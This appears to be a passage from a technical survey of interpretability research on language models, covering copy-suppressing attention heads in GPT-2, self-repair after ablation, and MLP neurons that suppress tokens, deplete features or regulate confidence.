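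effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept ÷ divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

The result was 76.9%. In the hundredth of cases where removing the head changed the output most, it was 88.1%.

These figures use the head's actual attention weights. In a stricter test, the researchers recalculated the attention from the predicted tokens' vectors alone, and the share explained fell to 25%. It rose to 61% after they included related tokens, such as plurals, and fitted two correction factors for every token in the vocabulary. So we understand what the head writes better than what triggers it. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's net effect on the model's loss (its prediction error), but only 45% if one adds up the sizes of the changes in loss on individual tokens, ignoring their direction.

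On average, the head lowers the loss, mostly through its direct contribution to the logits. About half of the benefit comes from the 5% of predictions where the head has the greatest effect, and 80% of a sample of these were cases of copy suppression. In one, the text reads "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", and the head lowers the score of a third "Adobe" in favour of "passwords". But the head makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better. This is fairly normal, since most heads in the last three layers make predictions worse on more than a quarter of tokens.

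### One head, several apparent jobs

Researchers can mistake a copy-suppressing head's role if they study it on only one task. On sentences about Mary and John, head 10.7 seems to be a mistake. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, the head lowers the score of the token that came next the first time. This is the reverse of what an induction head does, so McDougall and colleagues call such heads anti-induction heads. Head 10.7 scored higher than any other head in GPT-2 small both on this test and on suppression in the name task. Random tokens have no grammar, so the behaviour can't be specific to indirect objects.

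The same head has also appeared to favor true answers. Ortu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". When they made heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend more strongly to the false word, the model gave the true answer more often. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) reproduced this in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, where multiplying the heads' attention to the false word by ten increased the number of true answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000.

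Campregher's team then replaced the false statement with a true one. At the same setting, the share of true answers fell below 70%, whereas strengthening the heads should have made little difference if they suppressed falsehoods. The team also noticed that in 62% of the original prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer. Strengthening the heads produced the true answer on 71% of those prompts, against 23% of the rest. So the heads weaken the word the model was about to copy rather than supplying the fact, and the model gives another answer if something else in it supports that answer.

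### Self-repair

Removing the name movers does less damage than their contribution to the logits would suggest, because of self-repair by later components. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example of how suppression can produce self-repair. One component adds 1 to a logit, and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response to the first, for a net effect of 0.3. Without the first component, the second subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

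McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the self-repair in the name task happens this way. They removed the name movers and recorded the change in each later head's contribution to the correct name's lead. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the total change.

Other heads, called backup name movers, compensate differently. Like the name movers, they raise the logit of whatever name they attend to, but they attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying. Removing the name movers disinhibits them, so they attend more to "Mary" and copy that name instead. It isn't clear which signal inhibits them in the intact model. Most of the backup heads barely changed when the researchers deleted the direction that predicts "Mary" from the name movers' output.

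In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found both kinds of compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. A later attention layer often took over part of the replaced layer's role. Late MLP layers that normally lower the model's top prediction also lowered it less.

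Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads instead of whole layers, and tested them on a million tokens of ordinary text. They define self-repair as follows:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted better without the head.

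Some of the repair comes from normalization and needs no change in other heads or neurons. When a head's output is missing, normalization usually scales up the remaining contributions to the logits. If the correct token's logit is 15, a 2% increase adds 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they consider the figure rough. They had at first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in the model. The normalization effect persuaded them that at least some of it is a side effect of interventions that put the model in states it would never otherwise reach.

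*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the capacity to compensate is a "standing coefficient", already present in the intact model. On this view, setting a component's output to zero, to its average or to its value on another prompt changes how much of the same input the later components receive. The paper tests the idea on GPT-2 small's name circuit and on four instruction-tuned models from different families. The idea fits copy suppression well, since head 10.7 responds to the model's predictions on every prompt, with or without an ablation.

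### Why ablation misjudges importance

In Rushing and Nanda's example, the first component has a direct effect of 1, but removing it reduces the output by only 0.3. Both numbers are correct, but only the second includes how later components react. Ranking components by ablation therefore underrates those whose effects later components suppress or duplicate, while ranking by direct effect overrates them because later components cancel part of what they write.

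Backup heads are even easier to miss, because they do little in the intact model and removing one makes hardly any difference. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes removing the main components first, then measuring how much more the removal of each remaining component matters than it did in the intact model. On the name task in GPT-2 small, this method identified the known backup heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model.

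A search for the components that help the model complete a task may leave out negative heads, because they lower the right answer's score. The resulting circuit might give the right answer with more confidence than the full model does, so it would describe the model poorly even though it performed well on the task.

The distortion is tolerable for many purposes. Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair is usually partial and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so the most important ones still stand out. Results for components of borderline importance are less reliable. To reduce the distortion, Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalization or not replacing outputs with zero, since that replacement changes the length of the residual stream most.

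### Why training produces such heads

McDougall and colleagues say they do not know why language models form copy-suppressing heads, but they offer three possibilities. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, as another cause of the backup heads.

First, the heads may be correcting overconfidence. Suppose "love" and "war" are the only candidates, with logits of 2 and 1, so the model gives "love" a probability of 73%. Lowering its logit by 1.5 reduces this to 38%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct word, so this suppression lowers the loss by 0.84 if the answer is "war" and raises it by 0.66 if the answer is "love". It therefore lowers the average loss if "love" is right less than about 56% of the time, in which case 73% was too confident.

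Head 10.7 does reduce overconfidence in GPT-2 small, whereas most heads increase it. But a head that lowers the model's favourite prediction will tend to make it less confident whatever the reason it formed, and McDougall and colleagues accept that the effect may be incidental. (Some MLP neurons also regulate confidence, by other means.)

A fine-tuning experiment makes hedging look less likely to be the whole explanation. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small further on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The indirect object is always the right answer in this data, so hedging has little benefit. The right name's average lead rose to 11.56 logits after three passes through the data and to 26.83 after a hundred. The negative heads also became stronger. However, so did the name movers, and a head that responds to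 confident predictions could write more strongly simply because the predictions had become more confident.

Dropout might encourage a network to develop backups, since any component could be disabled during training. McGrath and colleagues found strong self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. Copy suppression does not require dropout either, since McDougall and colleagues also observed it in the Pythia models, a family of open models trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training might occasionally break components and so reward robustness, but they did not test this.

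Negative heads might instead exist to cancel a side effect of GPT-2's use of one matrix for both input and output. With a shared matrix, the vector that represents a word tends to raise that word's own logit, which biases the model toward repeating the word it has just read. The Pythia models are also evidence against this explanation, because they show copy suppression despite using separate matrices. But copy suppression is weaker in them, and the strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in models with a shared matrix. Sharing may therefore make such heads stronger without being the reason they exist.

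The remaining explanation is that the heads correct naive copying. Most words are more likely to appear in a text that already contains them, so a model can improve early in training by copying crudely. Later heads could then learn to suppress the wrong copies. If so, copying should develop before suppression.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, checked this in versions of three Pythia models saved at different points in training. In the smallest, with 160 million parameters, accuracy at choosing between the two names fell to 32% by step 2,000, well below chance, even though the model's overall prediction error was falling. Accuracy later rose to nearly 100%. At the low point, a group of 21 heads was favouring the repeated name, "John" in the example. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name raised the correct name's relative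 logit by 0.80. When the researchers changed the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads' output followed the new name, which showed that they were copying.

The suppression came later. In the fully trained model, one head does more than any other to lower the repeated name relative to the right one. At the low point, this head gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention, but a thousand steps later that share was 85%. Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the head's final weights into the early model, which raised the right name's lead from −0.75 to +0.85, 35% of the way to its final value. In the two larger models, the same experiment moved the lead 68% and 41% of the way.

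This is the best evidence so far for the naive-copying explanation, but the order of events doesn't prove that copying caused the suppression. Dahiya and Blondin note that testing this would require changing how copying develops during training and seeing whether suppression changes with it. The head they studied lowers the wrong name's score, while head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the right name's score, so the two heads may have formed for different reasons.

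Head 10.7 mostly doesn't suppress function words, but this doesn't show which explanation is right either. Seeing "the" once hardly makes another "the" more likely, so naive copying would not affect it much. But function words have shorter output vectors than average, which may lead to less confident predictions and makes a word less likely to predict itself under a shared matrix. McDougall and colleagues conclude that all three of their explanations fit.

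### Heads that divert attention

The circuit for Mary and John also contains heads that inhibit without lowering a logit themselves. The name movers could copy either name, but four subject-inhibition heads make them attend less to "John". Earlier heads detect that "John" appears twice and write this information at its second occurrence. The subject-inhibition heads attend to that position and write a vector that the name movers use to form their queries.

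Because softmax makes attention weights sum to 1, lowering the score for "John" increases attention to "Mary". If the two names have attention scores of 2 each and no other position matters, each gets half of the attention. Lowering the score for "John" to 0 gives "Mary" 88% and "John" 12%. The name movers then copy mostly "Mary", although no head has directly lowered the logit for "John". A researcher who looks only at direct contributions to the logits will see the promotion of "Mary" but miss the inhibition that caused it.

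Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, investigated what these heads send to the name movers. One can write the matrix that determines a head's output as a sum of simple pieces:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction in the residual stream and writes along another. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 pieces. Elhage and colleagues had proposed a score for how strongly two heads communicate, which compares the size of the product of their matrices with the sizes of the individual matrices. The score was too noisy to pick out the known connections when applied to whole matrices. When Merullo and colleagues scored each piece separately, one or two in each subject-inhibition head stood out clearly. The strongest piece in head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above average.

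They tested these pieces with an "inhibition score", which is the name mover's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated one. Deleting a head's strongest piece reduced the score by 7% to 14%, except in head 7.3. This is a fair amount for one direction in one head, especially with the signals from the other three heads left intact.

The researchers replaced the output of head 8.10 with a vector along the direction its strongest piece writes to, scaled up or down. Scaling it one way made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which was repeated. So the signal conveys which position to avoid, not which name. Neither sign of the signal is inhibitory in itself, since each inhibits one name and so favours the other. Merullo's team found related signals when the model recalls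 items from a list, and adjusting them often improved its accuracy by more than 20%.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Attribution graphs that freeze attention can't show this kind of inhibition. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of the gap. Before softmax, a head's attention score is the product of a query from the current position and a key from an earlier one. If sparse autoencoders express both positions as sums of features, the score splits into a sum over pairs:

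score = Σ (activation of query feature × activation of key feature × weight of the pair) + bias and error terms

A pair of features with a negative weight lowers the score only when both features are active. The two-by-two test applied to the score therefore gives a result equal to the pair's contribution. This makes the pair an interaction in the strict statistical sense even before any threshold, unlike a negative connection between two features.

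Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers found two sets of heads that check the match directly, though they had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. In "concordance" heads, the pair of yellow and banana features raises the attention from the colour word to "banana", while the pair of red and banana features lowers it. In "discordance" heads, these effects are reversed. Concordance heads pass on a signal that the statement is plausible, and discordance heads pass on a signal that it is false.

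The researchers confirmed this by adding a red feature and subtracting a yellow one on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads seem to check arithmetic such as 18 + 5 = 23.

A negative pair doesn't necessarily mean that the head attends less to a position, because only the differences between attention scores matter, as with logits. Explaining why a head ignores a word therefore requires comparing pairs across positions. Kamath and colleagues can calculate all the negative contributions but have to look for the important ones by hand, because they have no automatic way to find them. Self-repair also complicated their experiments. In one example, they had to alter between 3% and 10% of all heads to change the model's behaviour, because other heads began attending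 to the position instead. When they froze the attention of those other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough.

### Evidence from larger and newer models

McDougall and colleagues' detailed account covers one head in a model with 117 million parameters. When they repeated the test of attention weights on GPT-2 Medium, the two heads with the clearest results were among that model's three most negative heads in the name task. They do not claim to understand the mechanism in larger models.

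Campregher and colleagues found similar behaviour in Pythia-6.9B. Strengthening the heads that seemed to favour facts again made the model worse at repeating true statements, but its heads were more specialized. One had a strong effect when the answer was a place or a language and very little when it was an organization. Another favoured copying for places and opposed it for languages, so its average effect was close to zero and earlier studies could easily have overlooked it. The researchers compared only two models, from different families, so they can't be sure that model size explains the difference.

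Heads in a more recent model also reduce support for an answer when the prompt contains a negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies five such heads in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Setting their outputs to the values they have without the negation moved the balance between the original answer and the alternative by 21.4%, compared with 2.1% for random sets of heads. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the figures were 29.5% and 12.0%.

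For one of the five heads in the larger model, restoring only what it reads from the answer's own tokens made the original answer about 14% more likely. This would be expected whether the head suppresses copying under negation or just promotes the answer less than it normally does, so the restoration alone doesn't establish suppression.

Rushing and Nanda observed self-repair in several model families, including Llama. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested eight models other than GPT-2, from six architecture families. In all eight, the backup components it identified completed the circuit better than comparable random ones.

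Whole layers also often oppose each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors was about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated). The reversal occurred on nearly every token in ordinary use, with no components removed. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

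This is probably not large-scale copy suppression, because GPT-2, where researchers have found the clearest copy-suppressing heads, doesn't show the pattern. A layer can also reverse part of another's output without lowering any particular word's score. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. They doubt that the removal serves only to free up space, because a later layer could do that just as well, after more of the network had used the information.

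## Neurons that suppress tokens or erase what they detect

If successive layers reverse part of one another's output, some components must be writing against what is already in the residual stream. MLP neurons are obvious candidates. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), an influential early account of how they affect predictions, found little suppression. It concluded that MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens, and that a word usually loses first place because other words overtake it rather than because something pushes it down directly. Within two years, two other groups had found many neurons that suppress particular words.

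### Reading a neuron through the vocabulary

All three groups started by multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score times the neuron's activation is roughly what the neuron adds to that token's logit. If "tea" has a score of 0.5 and the neuron's activation is 4, the neuron adds about 2 to the logit for "tea". The groups differed in which scores they looked at.

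Geva and colleagues picked ten random neurons from each layer of GPT-2 and of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students read the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each neuron and noted any pattern shared by at least four tokens. One list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". In GPT-2, 37% of the listed tokens fit a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors.

A list of a neuron's highest-scoring tokens can show only what the neuron promotes. Suppose a neuron lowers the logit of every token that contains an opening parenthesis and barely affects the rest. Its 30 highest-scoring tokens will be whichever of the 50,000 in the vocabulary happen to score slightly above the others. The parenthesis tokens are at the bottom of the ranking, which the list leaves out, so an annotator will find no pattern and record the neuron as uninterpretable.

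The claim that promotion dominates is based on a second test, which doesn't have this blind spot. Using 2,000 text samples and a 24-layer GPT-2, Geva and colleagues picked the ten neurons with the largest output in each layer and recorded the score each gave to one token, weighted by the neuron's activation. When the token had just moved into first place and stayed there until the end, the highest of the ten scores averaged 8.5, the mean 1.3 and the lowest −4.9. When the token had just lost first place, the figures were 4.0, 0.1 and −3.6. The researchers took the mean of 0.1 as a sign that the layer doesn't eliminate such tokens directly.

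That inference is weak. A mean near zero with extremes of 4.0 and −3.6 suggests that strong positive and negative effects nearly cancelled. The scores also lack a baseline. If the same neurons raised the average token by 1, a score of 0.1 would amount to suppression. In the last two layers of this GPT-2, some of the ten neurons strongly suppressed the leading token. Geva and colleagues reported this and traced the extreme scores, both positive and negative, to small clusters that made up 1.7% of the model's neurons. These neurons were active mostly on very short inputs or when the next token was easy to guess.

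They also tested whether activating neurons for harmless words would make the model's output less toxic, as it should if the model works by promotion. Switching on ten hand-picked neurons cut the share of toxic completions from 58.5% to 30.8% on prompts chosen to provoke them, but raised perplexity from 21.7 to 25.3. This result can't settle the dispute, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities.

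### Neurons that write against their own trigger

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined both the tokens a neuron promotes most and those it suppresses most. They studied OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and ordinary ReLU neurons. In the first half of each model, they looked for token detectors, neurons that respond to one word whatever comes before it. To qualify, a neuron had to fire at least 95% of the time when one of up to five tokens was present, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activity. The five tokens are usually variants of the same word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". The largest model has 5,351 token detectors.

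One token-detecting neuron fires on "weather" and suppresses several forms of the same word, which are among its lowest-scoring tokens. Its highest-scoring tokens are "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow "weather", so a list of only the top tokens would miss the suppression. Over 80% of the token detectors write against the tokens that trigger them, compared with about half expected if the directions they read and write were unrelated.

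Voita and colleagues interpret this as the removal of information. The residual stream starts out representing the current word and has to end up representing the next one. These neurons seem to remove the current word, whereas researchers had generally assumed that later additions only obscure it. This is closer to the clearing of temporary storage that Elhage and colleagues had suspected than to lowering a prediction, since in an early layer the model may not yet be predicting anything in particular. The evidence comes from weights, and it assumes that the direction that predicts "weather" also marks it as the current word. This is plausible in a model that uses one matrix for input and output, but less so in others.

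### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used the scores for the whole vocabulary instead of either end. They classified neurons by three statistics of these scores:

- A prediction neuron raises a small set of related tokens and leaves the others almost unchanged. Its scores have high kurtosis, meaning that a few lie very far from the rest, and positive skew, meaning that those few lie above it. One such neuron raises whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.
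- A suppression neuron also has high kurtosis, but with negative skew. The neuron for opening parentheses is a real example.
- A partition neuron splits the vocabulary in two, so its scores have high variance. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

Skew and kurtosis depend only on how scores differ from their average, so they avoid the problem of the missing reference point.

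The researchers applied this to five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting weights. In all five, prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the model onward, until suppression neurons abruptly outnumber them at the very end. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern. Pythia uses separate input and output matrices, so the pattern can't be caused by GPT-2's use of one matrix for both.

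Gurnee and colleagues presented this as a refinement of the earlier claim, concluding that late MLP layers both promote and suppress tokens. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies examined different tokens and layers. Geva's team tracked the leading candidate, Voita's team tracked the current word in the first half of the model, and Gurnee's team found most of their suppression neurons in the last few layers, where the 2022 data also contain strong negative scores.

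Suppression neurons were far more active when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years fires most when the next token is a year. The neuron probably fires when a year is plausible but uncertain, not when a year is impossible. Several prediction and suppression neurons may together produce a better estimate than any of them alone. Copy-suppressing attention heads likewise respond to words the model is already predicting.

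The same study found neurons that inhibit an attention head rather than a token. A head that attends to the marker at the start of the text has less attention left for other tokens. In the median head of GPT-2 Medium, the vector copied from this marker is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so attending to it nearly switches the head off. One neuron in layer 4 inhibits a head in layer 5 in this way. When the researchers removed the neuron's contribution to that head's input, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew. This role would not show up in a list of the tokens the neuron promotes and suppresses.

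### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

The vocabulary scores describe only a neuron's output, so they can't show whether it erases what it detects. Gerstner and Schütze checked this directly from the weights by comparing a neuron's input with its output. For a ReLU neuron, they used the cosine between the input and output vectors. A cosine near 1 means that the neuron adds more of what it detected, which they call enrichment. A cosine near −1 means that it removes what it detected, which they call depletion. A cosine near 0 means that it writes something unrelated.

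A gated neuron has three weight vectors. It reads the residual stream x with w_gate and w_in and writes along w_out:

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

output = activation × w_out

Unlike ReLU, the smooth function Swish gives slightly negative outputs for slightly negative inputs. (Gemma models use a similar function.)

The classification uses only two of the three cosines between the three vectors. Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out doesn't change the neuron's behaviour, because the two reversals cancel, but it does reverse the sign of the cosine between w_gate and w_out. Only the size of that cosine therefore matters. Gerstner and Schütze count a cosine as clearly different from zero if its size exceeds 0.5, which they call a relatively permissive cutoff. This gives six classes. The shares below are for OLMo-7B, an open model with 352,256 MLP neurons, and include neurons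 whose third cosine doesn't fit the typical pattern for their class.

| Class | Cosine of w_in and w_out | Size of cosine of w_gate and w_out | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | −0.5 to 0.5 | above 0.5 | 6.8% |
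| Orthogonal output | −0.5 to 0.5 | below 0.5 | 54.6% |

Suppose one direction in the residual stream stands for the prediction "review", and its current value is 2. In an enrichment neuron, all three vectors point in this direction. If w_gate and w_in have length 1 and w_out has length 0.25, the w_gate and w_in readings are both 2. Swish turns the w_gate reading into 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 × 2 = 3.52. The neuron adds 0.25 × 3.52 = 0.88, which raises "review" from 2 to 2.88. Reversing w_in gives a depletion neuron. The w_in reading becomes −2, the activation becomes −3.52, and "review" falls from 2 to 1.12.

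In a conditional neuron, w_gate and w_in detect different things. Suppose w_gate detects that the next word should be a verb, w_in detects "review", and w_out points opposite to w_in, again with length 0.25. This is a conditional depletion neuron, and its effect depends on what both w_gate and w_in detect.

| "Verb expected" | "Review" | Activation | Change to "review" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.76 | −0.44 |
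| 2 | −1 | −1.76 | +0.44 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

In the first two rows, the neuron pushes the "review" component toward zero, subtracting the "review" direction if it is present and adding it if its opposite is present. The last row is a side effect of Swish. When the gate reading is slightly negative, the activation changes sign, so the neuron weakly reinforces the component it would otherwise shrink.

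Proportional change neurons can either promote or suppress the same token. In one such neuron in OLMo, the gate activates if "when" is not already a likely next word. The neuron then promotes "when" if time-related words are likely, and suppresses it further if they are unlikely.

### Where the depletion neurons are

Gerstner and Schütze applied the method to 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In all of them, the median cosine between w_in and w_out is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write to a direction they also read, and the share reaches half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of those neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class.

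The shift toward depletion is modest. In a layer with a negative median cosine, most neurons write at least slightly against the direction they detect, but most need not pass the −0.5 threshold. Across OLMo-7B, the two enrichment classes outnumber the two depletion classes by about nine to one. Few neurons have a cosine close to 1 or −1, so a depletion neuron doesn't remove a direction cleanly but also writes something related and new.

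The late depletion neurons and the late suppression neurons hardly overlap. Gerstner and Schütze cross-tabulated their classes with Gurnee's for OLMo-7B and found 1,729 prediction or suppression neurons. Only 275 of these were in any depletion class, and one of the 275 was a suppression neuron. One conditional depletion neuron, for instance, fires when "today" or "nowadays" is among the likely next words but "these" is not, and then promotes "these", as in "these days". It counts as a depletion neuron because it opposes what it detects, which is the absence of "these".

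The labels "prediction" and "suppression" are uncertain for gated neurons. A neuron in GPT-2 has almost no negative activations, so its output weights show which tokens it will raise and which it will lower. A gated neuron can have a strongly negative activation, which subtracts its output vector and swaps the raised and lowered tokens. Gerstner and Schütze guessed the usual sign of each neuron's activation from the cosine between its two reading vectors, but acknowledged that the guess is not very trustworthy because that cosine is close to zero for most neurons.

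*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron whose positive and negative activations occur on unrelated kinds of text. It has positive activations of around 2.8 on text about negative and positive quantities, including computer code with minus signs. Its strongest negative activation, −4.53, comes in a sentence beginning "Still, it wasn't until 1817", so anyone who looked only at positive activations would miss the neuron's strongest responses. The neuron's output vector promotes words such as "negative" and "positive" when the activation is positive. When the activation is negative, the neuron subtracts this vector, which suppresses those words in sentences about dates and durations, where they were probably unlikely anyway.

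A slightly negative gate value can reverse a neuron's effect. The clearest depletion neuron among Gerstner and Schütze's case studies is in OLMo's last layer and usually reduces support for "again", often where the text continues with "meanwhile" or "instead". However, after a word such as "once", where "again" is plausible but has only weak support, the gate value falls slightly below zero and the neuron reinforces "again".

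*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports a broader test, which reversed the sign of negative outputs from the 2% of neurons in each layer whose inputs depart most from a bell-shaped distribution. Perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277. Setting the positive outputs of the same neurons to zero did less damage, though setting a value to zero changes it only half as much as reversing it. The result shows that the rest of the model depends on the sign of these values, but not that the negative values suppress anything.

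Older and newer models also differ in where these neurons appear, and the difference is unexplained. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that in GPT-2, the neurons whose input and output vectors point in nearly opposite directions are mostly in the first quarter of the network and are active on a large share of tokens. The OPT neurons that write against their triggers are also in the first half. In the newer, gated models, depletion happens late in the network. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that late depletion removes information the model no longer needs for the next token, but they left the ablation experiments that would test this for later work.

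### Does late suppression control confidence?

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, counted prediction and suppression neurons in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the model and are most common about 85% of the way through. Suppression neurons are densest in the final layers of every model. In Phi models they make up as much as 25% of a layer, several times the density in GPT-2 or Pythia.

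Lad and colleagues propose that the last layers sharpen the prediction. The suppression neurons there might delete features that are no longer useful, lower the scores of words that don't fit, or adjust the model's confidence in either direction. For example, if the model gives "war" 60% and "peace" 30%, suppressing "peace" makes it more confident and suppressing "war" makes it less confident. In some Pythia models, the predictions become less certain in the final layers, which the researchers interpret as a reduction in overconfidence. They could have interpreted an increase in certainty as sharpening, so the direction of the change is not evidence for the hypothesis.

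In another experiment they trained simple classifiers to tell from a neuron's activation whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, and groups of neurons did better than any single one. This agrees with Gurnee's observation that suppression neurons fire when the words they suppress are likely. However, a classifier shows only what information a neuron carries, not its effect. The ablations in this study removed whole layers, so they can't isolate the effect of the suppression neurons either.

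The best evidence that neurons regulate confidence concerns a much smaller group, which hardly changes any token's score directly. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. It had an unusually long output vector, which training penalizes, but its effect on scores varied less across tokens than that of any other neuron in the model. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the ranking of tokens stayed almost the same, but the probabilities became more even. They called it an entropy neuron, after the measure of how spread out a probability distribution is.

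### How entropy neurons work

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how entropy neurons work in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. A few directions in the residual stream have almost no influence on the logits. In GPT-2 Small these are roughly the dozen least influential of 768, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely along them. Their output makes the final vector longer without favouring any token, so the last normalization divides the vector by a larger number and shrinks all the logits together.

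Suppose the useful part of the final vector has length 3 and gives two candidate tokens logits of 3 and 1, so the first has a probability of 88%. An entropy neuron adds a component of length 4 at right angles to it. The vector now has length 5, so the useful part counts for three fifths as much as before. The logits become 1.8 and 0.6, and the first token's probability falls to 77%. Direct logit attribution would assign this neuron no contribution, because it treats the denominator as fixed.

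To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron's activation to its average and measured the change in loss, first letting the normalization denominator change and then holding it at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the two results were about the same. For the six entropy neurons they chose, holding the denominator fixed removed much of the effect. Around 80% of the effect went through normalization in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

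The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small makes the model's predictions less confident. Capping its activation at its average slightly improved predictions that were already right and increased the loss on confident mistakes. In one text, the model was almost sure that "Mes" would continue as "Mesotherapy", which was wrong, and the neuron reduced the resulting loss. The neuron is particularly active when a passage repeats, since the model then becomes very sure of what comes next. Capping it reduced entropy by up to 70% on 100-token passages repeated once, and by up to 20% on repeated phrases in ordinary text.

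Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, help to activate the neuron. When the researchers made the most important of these heads attend only to the start of the text, the neuron's average activation during repetition fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond to a signal that something is repeating, regardless of the words.

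Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that regulate confidence by changing logits directly. These token-frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This changes the model's confidence because its predictions tend toward overall token frequencies when it is very uncertain. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers common tokens and raises rare ones. This brings the predictions closer to the overall frequencies, not further away, because the model predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. The neuron's suppression therefore corrects a bias across the whole vocabulary rather than targeting a particular token.

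The neuron's effect depends on the text, though. It makes the model less confident on ordinary text, but ablating it and two similar neurons increased entropy on repeated passages, so there they had been making the model more confident. Gurnee and colleagues had also seen cases in which higher activation of their entropy neuron lowered entropy. "Confidence-regulating" fairly describes what these neurons affect, but they can either raise or lower confidence.

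### Later tests

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests the mechanism in versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned to work without the normalization that entropy neurons rely on. In the original GPT-2 Medium, removing the three strongest entropy neurons lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The model without normalization is overconfident, as expected if its entropy neurons no longer work. But this can't explain the whole difference between the two models, because with the three neurons removed, their entropies matched while their losses still differed by about 2%.

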